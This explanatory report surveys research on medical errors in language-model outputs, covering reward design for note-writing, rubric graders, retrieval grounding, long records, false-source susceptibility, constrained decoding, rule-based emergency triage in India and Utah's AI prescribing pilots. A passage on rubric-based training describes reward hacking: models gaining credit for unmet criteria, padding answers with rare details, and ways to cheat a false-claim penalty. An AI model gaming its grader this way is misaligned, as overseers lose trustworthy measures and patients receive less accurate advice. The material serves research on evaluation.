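After a model was trained on 800 conversations, the share of unsupported claims in its notes fell from 15.6% to 10.1%, and the share of the conversation's claims missing from the notes fell from 35.4% to 30.8%. On a second collection, which wasn't used in training, unsupported claims fell from 11.4% to 9.2% and missing claims from 34.8% to 30.4%. Some missing claims were too minor to count as clinical omissions. The F1 reward used in training also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a trivial error.

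The same grading method produced both the training rewards and these results, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that grader. When GPT-5 compared notes from the second collection, it chose the trained model's more often for completeness and brevity, but its choices on factuality were almost evenly split.

Another kind of grader uses a rubric, a list of criteria with positive weights for what an answer should contain and negative weights for what it should avoid. The reward adds up the sizes of the weights for the positive criteria the answer meets and the negative ones it avoids, then divides by the total size of all the weights. A rubric for the invented patient might give +5 for stating that apixaban stopped, +5 for mentioning the bleed and −4 for inventing a family history. A draft with both facts and the invention would score 10/14, or 0.71. A draft that omitted the bleed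 but invented nothing would score 9/14, or 0.64. Whoever sets the weights decides how much an invention lowers the score compared with an omission.

Models can also learn to exploit the grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the model had just begun to pass. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the share of these criteria that all three judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common grading mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which graders give high scores for information that isn't in the answer.

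A stronger grader didn't fully solve the problem. Judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct and less concise. A rubric that lists the facts an answer needs can't also list every false statement a longer answer might add.

The predecessor of Baichuan-M3, a medical model from February 2026, had the same problem. It added rarer clinical details to gain the last few rubric points. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes an additional grader that splits each answer into atomic claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each one. This grader checks whether the claims are medically correct, but not whether they match a patient's record.

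A simple penalty on the share of false claims would be easy to cheat. A model with two false claims among 20 could halve its error rate by adding 20 true but useless ones, or it could write very short answers. Baichuan's developers therefore grouped repeated claims and gave more weight to those central to the answer. They also kept the penalty near zero until the rubric reward reached about 0.75, so that the model would first learn to give useful answers. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, fell from 66.2 to 65.1.

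### When does guessing pay?

All these rewards affect how willing a model is to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while abstaining still scores zero. A model that is right with probability p can expect

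p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 60% it loses 0.6 points, so the model should abstain. This works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

The rule is harder to apply to summaries, because leaving out a doubtful fact may count as an omission. If an omission loses one point, the confidence needed to justify stating a fact falls from 75% to 50%. Sometimes the summary can say that the record is unclear, which avoids choosing between stating the fact and omitting it.

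The F1 reward that Jhaveri and colleagues used encourages a model to include even less certain claims. If each correct claim in a note matches one claim in the conversation, F1 equals twice the number of correct claims divided by the total number of claims in the note and the conversation together. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. Their trained model reached an F1 of 0.78, at which point adding a claim with a 40% chance of being correct would raise the expected score. A developer who wanted fewer invented facts could give precision more weight, but the model would then omit more facts.

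### Specialised medical models and newer general ones

The evidence is mixed on whether specialised medical models make fewer medical errors than general ones. *Baichuan-M3* reports that its specialised model scored 44.4 out of 100 on HealthBench's hard questions, higher than the general GPT-5.2, though the model's own developers ran the comparison. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, with rubrics from 262 physicians.

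A HealthBench score combines many qualities, so it can move in the opposite direction to factual accuracy, as it did when Baichuan's developers penalised false claims. Some developers also train on HealthBench cases. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of them for training and the other 1,000 for testing, so a high score on the test cases may partly reflect familiarity with the rubrics' style.

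*InclusionMed* (2026) describes two newer tests that are closer to hospital work. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions and adjusts scores for length, because longer answers can influence automatic graders. PhysicianBench has 100 cases in which a model must retrieve information from a simulated patient record, take actions and document them.

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested hallucination more directly, with 4,695 dialogues and case reports that contain misleading details. Claude-4-Sonnet, a general model from 2025, had the lowest hallucination rate, 29.1%, and the highest was 59.0%. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the questions were designed to provoke errors. The rate is the share of rubric criteria that an answer fails, so it also includes some omissions. In one published example, a criterion requires the answer to discuss kidney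 function.

In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 general and medical models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. At each point in a patient's care, the models received only the information known by then. The study counted wrong decisions separately from missing ones. In staging, which classifies how far the cancer has spread, wrong decisions were the main failure (48.2%). Missing decisions were more common than wrong ones during the initial work-up (33.4%) and follow-up (30.4%).

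GPT-5.1, a general model, had the best overall score for decisions, at 85.6 out of 100. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, had the worst, at 29.8, though size explains some of that gap. On treatment questions, the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B scored higher than GPT-5.1 for identifying and using the relevant evidence (90.6 to 82.6), but much lower for its decisions (69.3 to 94.3).

Specialised training has a clearer advantage when it matches the exact task. In *EHR-R1*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on millions of examples from hospital records. On tasks such as predicting a patient's diagnosis or next test, it had an F1 score of 0.674, while GPT-4o and MedGemma-27B, a medical model without that training, both scored 0.316. The test records came from the same Boston database as the training data, so part of the advantage may come from learning that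 hospital's practices. But the model also scored highest on risk predictions using Stanford records, which suggests that some of the skill transfers.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models have helped. Without extra training, GPT-4 made fewer errors than either fine-tuned version of Llama 2. More capable models should also read their sources more accurately, which could reduce the contradictions that cleaning and DPO did not remove.

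But a newer or larger model isn't always more faithful. In the study by Seethakantha and colleagues, GPT-5 made 36 unsupported claims, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama made 29. GPT-5's summaries scored higher for relevance, so it may have made more unsupported claims only because it stated more facts. In the cancer study, GPT-5.1 scored better overall for decisions than the later GPT-5.6-Luna, although the two may differ in size as well as age.

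Progress is also uneven across tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 for decisions about diagnosis but only 54.2 for staging, even though it identified the relevant evidence well in both. The best staging score among the 30 models was 56.0. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and later models may well do better.

Omissions are harder to fix through capability alone, because they depend on what the reader wants. Zhang and colleagues found that broad requests lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models. Detailed, checklist-like requests raised it, but also led to more claims that the record didn't support and more violations of safety requirements. A more capable model might make this trade-off less severe, but someone would still have to specify how a particular hospital weighs a missing fact against a doubtful one.

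Training can build such a policy into the model's weights, but then nobody can read it. Suppose a hospital decides that every summary must explain why a blood thinner was stopped. If the policy is a written rule, staff can edit one line and record the date of the change. If it exists only in the weights, developers have to prepare new examples or rewards, retrain the model and retest everything else, because training for one quality can damage another. For example, fine-tuning on doctors' summaries improved fluency but nearly doubled the number of unsupported claims.

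Developers can publish their training examples and rubrics, which show what the developers rewarded but not what the model learned. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used were readable, but the model still earned credit for criteria it hadn't met. A hospital can also write its policy into the prompt, where staff can inspect and change it, although the model may not follow it every time. That is a reason to keep the rules outside the model for decisions such as which patients need urgent care.

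## Does tying the model to patient records and medical literature reduce errors?

A hospital that can't retrain its model can instead supply it with the patient's record or published medical evidence and instruct it to answer from that text. Developers call this grounding. In the few published checks, grounded systems rarely invented facts about a patient. More often, they missed the right note, used an outdated one, or repeated an error already in the record.

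### How a system finds the right passages

A patient's record can run to hundreds of notes, and medical literature to millions of papers. Most systems can't put all of that into one prompt, so they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has five steps:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
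3. When a clinician asks a question, the same model converts the question into a vector, and software ranks the chunks by how closely their vectors match it.
4. The software pastes the top chunks, perhaps 10 or 20, into the prompt along with the question and an instruction to use only that material.
5. The language model writes the answer and labels each claim with the chunk it came from. The software turns the labels into links.

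The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector d, it is

similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (length of q × length of d)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A chunk at (4, −3) scores 0. A high score means that the chunk and the question are about similar things, but the chunk can still be false or out of date. Two notes that contradict each other about penicillin can have almost the same score.

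Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, tested whether relevant examples help models find medical errors more than random examples do. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, medical texts in which annotators had planted errors. Each model searched for the errors with no examples, with ten random examples of already-checked texts, and with ten examples retrieved because they were the most similar to the text. Random examples helped the models find more errors but also caused more false alarms. Retrieved examples cut the false-alarm rate by about 15% and raised the share of erroneous sentences found by 5% to 10%.

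This is a clean comparison because only the examples changed, not the models or texts. But the retrieved examples were solved cases, not facts about the patient, so the result doesn't show how much grounding the model in the patient's record would help.

Scout, Duke's system for answering questions about a patient's record, adds a planning stage in which a language model first decides which searches the question needs. If a doctor asks how a drug affected a patient's lab results, Scout can look up when the drug was ordered and then fetch the results from that period. Separate programs handle notes, lab values and other data, and each passes on the identifier of every item it used. Scout uses these identifiers to create the links in its answer. For notes, an "evidence card" shows the passage behind the claim.

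### The Scout trial

Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested the system with 20 doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed ten cases, such as summarising a cancer patient's history for a meeting of specialists. They used Scout for five cases and the electronic health record alone for the other five, and were randomly assigned which to use first. The 200 completed cases drew on 70 patients' charts. Participants had to verify Scout's output before submitting it. A senior physician in each specialty then scored the work from 0 to 10 without knowing who had produced it or how.

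| Outcome | Effect of using Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 37.6% shorter (6.03 minutes instead of 9.67) | 31.1% to 43.5% shorter |
| Accuracy score | 0.20 points higher | 0.20 lower to 0.61 higher |
| Completeness score | 0.84 points higher | 0.44 to 1.24 higher |
| Relevance score | 0.05 points higher | 0.33 lower to 0.43 higher |

Gao and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of less than half a point, and all three quality scores met that standard. Accuracy may not have changed. The gain in completeness is more convincing, although the trial's plan didn't include a test for improvement. This gain suggests fewer omissions, perhaps because software can search more of a chart in six minutes than a person can in ten.

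The trial compared people using Scout with people searching by hand. No group used the same model without retrieval or links, so the trial didn't measure how much either feature contributed. The scores were for work that a person had already checked, so they don't measure how many errors the raw drafts contained. Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points out of 100 lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that searching a chart by hand makes people more familiar with it, and so more confident in the result.

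### Does the source support the claim?

A citation is useful only if the cited passage supports the claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (February 2024) reported that about 30% of statements by GPT-4 with retrieval lacked support from the source they cited. GPT-4 is now outdated, but the test showed that adding retrieval doesn't guarantee accurate citations.

More recently, Gao and colleagues checked every claim in five of Scout's outputs against the patients' charts. Of 187 claims, six (3.2%) were unsupported, and two of those were true but lacked a proper citation. The main errors were using old information that a newer note contradicted and putting symptoms in the wrong category. Every claim had some related content in the chart, so none was entirely invented.

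The drop from 30% to 3.2% doesn't measure progress, because the Stanford test concerned medical references, the Duke check concerned patients' charts, and the models and checking methods were different. Five outputs are also too few for a reliable rate, since one bad output could have doubled it. Scout's outputs averaged 37 claims each, so even a 3.2% rate means more than one unsupported claim per output on average. An LLM judge, a language model that checks another's work, reviewed all 70 outputs, but in these five it was wrong about 11 of the 17 claims it flagged.

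Models can also cite medical papers that don't exist. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, searched PubMed and CrossRef, two large indexes of publications, for the citations that five models gave in answers about orthodontics. They argue that researchers should count invented citations separately from invented treatment protocols, because the two errors would lead a clinician to do different things. A system that builds its links from stored identifiers, as Scout does, can largely prevent invented citations, but it can still cite a real document for a claim that the document doesn't support.

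### A wrong answer with correct citations

Suppose a patient has 400 notes, and a doctor asks for a summary that includes allergies. The system fetches the 20 highest-ranked notes. Only one note in the record mentions that the patient's face swelled after a dose of penicillin. It comes from an emergency visit eight years ago and is mostly about a broken wrist, so it ranks 35th. Several of the top 20 contain a template line, "no known allergies", which closely matches the question. The draft summary therefore reads "No known allergies" and cites three of those notes.

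Each of the three links opens a real note that contains the cited words, so a doctor who checked them would find nothing wrong and might prescribe a penicillin.

The draft matches the 20 notes in the prompt but contradicts the full record. This error is especially likely when a draft states that something is absent. One note is enough to support "allergic to penicillin", but supporting "no known allergies" requires reading all 400. The wording "none of the 20 notes searched records an allergy" would at least have shown the doctor how little of the record the system had checked.

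Fetching 40 notes would have solved the problem here, but nobody knows in advance how far down the list the important note will be. The risk of missing at least one note also grows with the number of notes needed. If a summary needs ten facts from different notes, and the system has an independent 95% chance of fetching each note, it has about a 60% chance of fetching all ten (0.95^10).

Reading the record's allergy list directly is safer than relying on a similarity ranking to find allergies. Scout can retrieve allergy entries as a separate type of data. This works only if somebody added the penicillin reaction to the list, and in this example the emergency doctor may have recorded it only in the note.

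A search can also return nothing useful, and the model may then make up an answer. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an experiment in which master's student Siddharth Vohra asked models about medical images without attaching any. In 18% of cases, the models made up a diagnosis from the person's age, gender and race. When asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for roughly 77% of young Black patients. The experiment didn't involve retrieval, but it is a good reason for software to check that a search found something useful before the model starts writing.

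### Loading the whole record instead

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so some systems can skip retrieval and load the entire record. This is called the long-context approach. In the penicillin example, the crucial note would at least reach the model.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The researchers ran 14 open models on their own hardware, so no patient data left the secure environment, and asked 1,664 questions about details such as tumour type and past treatment. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B from 2024, answered 95.3% correctly, compared with 45.4% for a simple program that searched for matching words.

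An oncologist reviewed the best model's answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and judged 48 of them, or 2.9% of all answers, to be clinically significant errors. The test asked roughly nine questions per patient, so this is about one significant error for every four patients.

The task was easier than everyday use in several ways. The prompts listed the permitted answers. The researchers excluded the 12.6% of questions that the oncologist had answered differently on two occasions, which probably included many of the hardest. The records contained only material relevant to breast cancer, and the longest was about 27,000 tokens. If the 400 notes in the penicillin example averaged 500 words, they would come to about 260,000 tokens, nearly ten times as many.

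Longer records may reduce accuracy. The best model's accuracy was 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% on the longest, although these groups also differed in their patients and questions. Accuracy dropped much more when a record exceeded a model's limit. Llama-Poro-2-70B, a model adapted to Finnish that could accept only 8,192 tokens, fell from 92.6% to 6.2%. A hospital therefore needs to know how much text its system can take, and which part of a record the software drops when the record is too long.

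Models can also misread notes that are in the prompt. They did well on facts that a pathology report states in one place, such as which breast had the tumour, but worse when they had to put events in order. Accuracy on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% between models. The best model also answered 16 questions correctly in one phrasing but made a clinically significant error in another phrasing with the same meaning.

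Saukkoriipi and colleagues argue that retrieval struggles when nobody can tell in advance which parts of a history will matter. That is plausible, but they didn't test a retrieval system on the same questions, so their study can't show which method makes fewer errors. In the penicillin example, a long-context model would still have to weigh one old note more heavily than a template line repeated in many newer ones.

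### When the source itself is false

Neither method checks whether the text it supplies is true. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of false text by writing 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up test, sign or disease, and giving them to six models. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

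The models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 66% of cases. The researchers then added a caution to the prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. This reduced the rate to 44%.

The same group later repeated the test on GPT-5, as Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) report in *New Model, Old Risks?*:

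| Model | Repeated the false detail, no caution | With a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (the best of the six) | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one. Perhaps newer models follow instructions more closely, so they go along with a false premise by default but also respond more strongly to a warning. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

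Omar and colleagues also tried setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always choose the most likely next token. This made no significant difference. The false detail is already in the prompt, so the most likely continuation tends to include it.

They call these errors hallucinations, although the models were following a false source. An instruction to stick to the record could therefore make such errors more likely. The caution also has limits. "Serum neurostatin" doesn't exist, so a model can in principle recognise the error, but a penicillin allergy entered in the wrong patient's chart looks like any other allergy. And since every case contained a false detail, the test couldn't measure how often the caution makes a model reject a true but unusual detail.

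A larger study by much of the same team, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, used more realistic material. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers tested models on real discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and the 300 invented cases. Several models accepted an altered summary that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's press release gives the study's size as nine models and more than a million prompts, but a Lancet commentary in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* gives it as 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

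Models accepted errors more often in discharge notes than in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that appeals to authority also made models more likely to accept a false claim, while most other kinds of faulty argument made them less likely to. This matters for grounding because a hospital system supplies almost all its text as authoritative clinical notes. The commentary also reports that GPT-4o was the least susceptible model and that models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones.

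Text from outside the patient record can mislead a model even when it is true. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. Adding a clearly labelled drug advert raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. That drug may have been a reasonable choice in some cases, but the advert gave the models no new facts about the patient. A system that searches the web for medical evidence could also pick up promotional text, so hospitals have good reason to restrict which sources it can search.

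Short reminders in the prompt have also helped with the broader problem of unsafe choices. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a test of 20 models on prepared clinical instructions. With a brief safety reminder, the share of potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. Reminders cost almost nothing, so hospitals may as well use them, but about three in five of the potentially harmful choices remained.

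### Which errors grounding leaves

The draft summary for the invented patient on apixaban contained one error of each kind, and grounding would help most with the hallucinated family history of stroke. If every claim must link to a source, the model has no source to link for this one, and software or a reader can spot the missing link.

The inaccuracy that the team continued apixaban is harder to prevent because the admission medication list seems to support it. The system also has to fetch the later note about the bleed, and the model has to treat that note as overriding the list. Scout's use of outdated information was an error of this type.

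Grounding could either prevent or cause an omission like the missing bleed. A thorough search can find events that a hurried doctor would miss, which may explain the higher completeness scores in the Scout trial. But if the search doesn't retrieve the relevant note, the model can't mention the bleed, and checking the citations won't reveal the omission.

If a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a link to that record would only make the error look well supported. Correcting it would take outside evidence, such as an allergy test.

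Whether this reduces errors depends largely on what the system retrieves. A hospital can require every discharge summary to draw on the allergy list, the current medications and the most recent notes, even if their similarity scores are low.

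## Do rules, fixed formats and narrow tasks prevent errors?

A model given the right parts of a record can still write anything. A hospital can restrict it by fixing the output format, leaving the final decision to written rules, or using the system only for simple cases. A fixed format can rule out a billing code that doesn't exist, but not a real code for the wrong operation. Written rules helped a service in India that sorts patients' messages by urgency catch far more emergencies, but in testing it still missed about one in five.

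### Blocking invalid outputs

A cautionary line in a prompt is a request, and the model may not follow it. Constrained decoding is stricter because it changes how the software picks each token. Developers first write a schema, an exact description of the permitted outputs, such as a form with one field for the drug and another for the dose. At each step, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid form. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

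new probability of a permitted token = old probability / S

Here S is the total probability that the model gave to all the permitted tokens.

Apixaban comes in 2.5 mg and 5 mg tablets. Suppose the schema permits only those two doses, and each dose is one token. The model gives "5" a probability of 45%, "2.5" 30%, "10" 15%, and everything else 10%. The two permitted doses add up to 75%, so S is 0.75. Dividing by S raises "5" to 60% and "2.5" to 40%, and "10" can't appear.

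If the patient takes 2.5 mg, the most likely output is still 5 mg, twice the right dose. Rescaling keeps the permitted doses in the same proportion, so it adds no information about which is correct. It can also hide doubt, because the result would again be 60% and 40% if the model had given "5" only 1.2% and "2.5" only 0.8%. A very low S can be a sign that the form doesn't suit the patient, and the software could refer such cases to a person.

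The schema would block the correct dose for patients in their first week of apixaban treatment for a blood clot, who usually take 10 mg twice a day. The invented patient whose doctors stopped apixaban after a bleed has no current dose, so constrained decoding would force the model to output a false one unless the schema includes a "not taking" option.

### Wrong codes that look right

A study of billing codes gives an idea of how many errors a fixed format could block. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, gave GPT-5 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours in the membranes around the brain. In August and September 2025, they asked it for the German procedure codes for each operation, using five set-ups:

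| Material supplied with each report | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinated codes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 | 132 |
| The official code catalogue | 44 | 51 | 78 |
| Written rules for coding meningioma surgery | 79 | 8 | 21 |
| Phrases from 50 earlier reports, with their codes | 70 | 2 | 35 |
| All three | 86 | 6 | 14 |

A report counted as correct only if GPT-5 gave every code that applied. The group's previous study, which used looser criteria, found that surgeons coded 69% of reports correctly.

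The catalogue halved the number of hallucinated codes, but they still appeared in about as many reports (38, compared with 37 without it). It may mainly have prevented the worst failures. Without it, every code GPT-5 gave in nine of the reports was unrelated to the operation, and with it this never happened. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the catalogue helped so little because it describes the codes without explaining how to apply them. The written rules did explain this, and most of the improvement came from adding the rules alone. The size of the gain is uncertain because, for each of the two weakest set-ups, the paper gives 44 correct and 66 incorrect reports out of 100, which add up to 110.

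The study counted a code as a hallucination if it didn't exist or didn't match the report. Its averages imply 94 non-existent codes and 78 real but misapplied ones across the five set-ups. Constrained decoding, which the study didn't test, would have blocked the non-existent codes but not the misapplied ones.

Even for the 94, blocking may not be the best response, because the model might write a real but wrong code instead. A program can find a non-existent code by looking it up in the catalogue, but someone has to read the report to find a misapplied one. It may therefore be safer to let the model write freely and send any unknown code to a human coder.

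### When the prompt contains every fact

A narrow task can also leave a model with fewer details to fill in. US insurers often require doctors to request approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write request letters for 45 invented patients. The prompts supplied the diagnosis and its code, the requested drug and dose, and the results of earlier treatments. Awan and Raza found no hallucinations in the 135 letters.

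They reviewed only five letters in detail, which is too few to rule out a high error rate.

The review also checked for only certain kinds of invented details, such as drugs, test results and insurers' policies. It didn't check the billing codes for the treatment, which appeared in 45 of the letters. The prompts apparently didn't supply these codes, so they probably came from the models' training data. Under a strict definition, each code is a hallucination even if it is correct.

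The other 90 letters had no billing code, and only 12 of the 135 stated how long the approval should last. Awan and Raza recommend using ordinary software to add these details from databases, since it can copy a code exactly. They also expect more hallucinations with real patients, whose records are often incomplete.

### Leaving the decision to written rules

Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. Its nurses have to spot the messages that describe an emergency. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe TRACE, a system that has helped the nurses do this since June 2026. It has three steps:

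1. Gemini-2.5-Flash translates the message into English.
2. The same model picks out the symptoms, using a list that matches 745 everyday phrases to 184 standard symptoms. For example, "baby is not moving" becomes "reduced fetal movement". It also notes details such as the stage of pregnancy.
3. An ordinary program compares the symptoms and details with rules that clinicians wrote, originally 231 of them. Reduced fetal movement is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first. Burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only if the patient also has a fever.

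Jagga and colleagues compared TRACE with two systems in which the model made the whole decision. One had only a list of danger signs, like the service's previous system, and the other had the clinicians' rules in its prompt. The test used 427 real messages, of which clinicians had classed 147 as emergencies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were emergencies, and recall is the share of emergencies that the system flagged. The last two columns follow from those percentages:

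| System | Precision | Recall | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs | 65.4% | 56.5% | 64 | 44 |
| Model with the clinicians' rules | 58.6% | 83.7% | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE | 62.0% | 81.0% | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the rules, and moving the decision out of the model made little further difference. TRACE missed four more emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms than the model given the same rules, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The labels are also uncertain, because the two clinicians who assigned them agreed on only 83% of messages.

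The stronger argument for TRACE is that staff can find the cause of an error and fix it. In one case, TRACE missed a pregnant woman's blood pressure reading of 167. The model had correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule applied only to patients enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, so clinicians could widen the rule. In another, a woman asked what to do if an unborn baby had swelling on its lungs, and the model recorded that she herself had difficulty breathing. The rules were fine there, so the engineers had to correct the extraction.

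Jagga and colleagues chose not to fine-tune a model for the same reason. The medical team couldn't have read a policy stored in its weights or changed it without retraining. TRACE lets clinicians change rules themselves, and they had added 48 since launch. Processing a message with TRACE costs about 1.5 times as much as with the model that has the rules in its prompt, though both cost less than a tenth of a cent per message.

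Jagga and colleagues argue that clinicians can add rules without an expensive new evaluation. This is true for the model, because a new rule doesn't affect which symptoms it extracts. But a rule that is too broad can cause false alarms. For example, one rule flagged any prolonged bleeding after birth, including in a woman whose bleeding had lasted a month after a caesarean. Adding a symptom needs more caution, because the symptom list is in the model's prompt and changing it could affect what the model extracts from other messages.

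After launch, TRACE processed 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flagged messages as false alarms, less than half the 38% in the test. The drop is surprising because emergencies were more common in the test messages, which should have made false alarms a smaller share of flags there. The new rules may have helped, but busy nurses may also have left some false alarms unmarked. The finding that missed emergencies didn't increase also depends on nurses reporting them.

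### Checking for emergencies before and after the answer

TRACE helps nurses, but some systems reply to patients directly. These need guardrails that stop the model from giving an ordinary answer to someone who needs urgent care. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India with two such guardrails. Before the model answers, software compares the woman's message with written rules and descriptions of dangerous symptoms. If it finds a match, it sends advice that experts wrote in advance. Otherwise the model drafts an answer from medical guidelines, and a second check looks for signs of danger in the draft.

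The researchers tested the checks on questions about 150 invented patients, each asked in English, Hindi and Assamese, for a total of 450 tests. The system escalated 239 of the 270 cases that needed care (88.5%) and 24 of the 180 cases that didn't need care. It caught 97% of immediate emergencies but only 80% of cases that needed care the same day. In another 14 immediate emergencies, it advised seeking care that day rather than at once.

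The check on the draft produced 160 of the 263 escalations. A system that checked only the patient's message would have given an ordinary answer in all 160 cases, although some were false alarms. The check on the message may not have flagged these cases because patients describe symptoms in vague or everyday language, while a draft answer may name the danger more clearly.

These results can't show whether MATRI is better than TRACE, because invented patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones. The chatbot answered 17 of 781 real questions with a prewritten reply, and experts judged 15 of those replies appropriate. But the experts reviewed only cases in which a guardrail had acted, so their review didn't cover any emergencies that the guardrails missed.

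### Checking doses and drug interactions

Written rules suit medication checks because many of the limits are already known. A program can compare a drafted dose with the permitted range for the patient's age, weight and kidney function. It can also look up every pair of the patient's drugs in a table of dangerous interactions. A patient who takes ten drugs has 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). A program can check them all instantly, but a tired doctor might not check every one. Ordinary software could also do the dose arithmetic that Duke's model sometimes got wrong.

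These checks work only if the program reads the drug and dose correctly. Awan and Raza's letter-checking software reported that one letter mentioned citalopram, an antidepressant that wasn't in the patient's case. The letter named escitalopram, a different drug whose name contains "citalopram". Their scoring program also marked a letter as too informal because it found "lol" inside "carvedilol", a heart drug. A medicines database with a unique code for each drug would avoid such mistakes, but a person or program would still have to match the model's text to the right code.

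A draft can also pass every check when it lists a dose within the normal range for a drug that the patient's doctors have stopped. Catching that error requires comparing the draft with the patient's current orders.

There is little published evidence on how well such checks work with language models. According to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, state officials say that an AI system from Doctronic screens for dangerous interactions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the system's first five months, but they don't measure that screening separately.

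### Limiting the system to simple cases

Doctronic's system also has a narrow task. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. It recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors reviewed all of these decisions. They agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, about six or seven were renewals that needed more information, and about nine were referrals the doctors considered overcautious.

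Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than writing a new one, but it isn't always simpler, because it can require a doctor to reassess the patient for side effects and new interactions. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot for this reason.

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. The pilot is a clear example of limiting what a system can do. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults and can prescribe only approved topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that clinicians handle any other medication. The system uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire, so its results won't show how well a language model reads medical notes.

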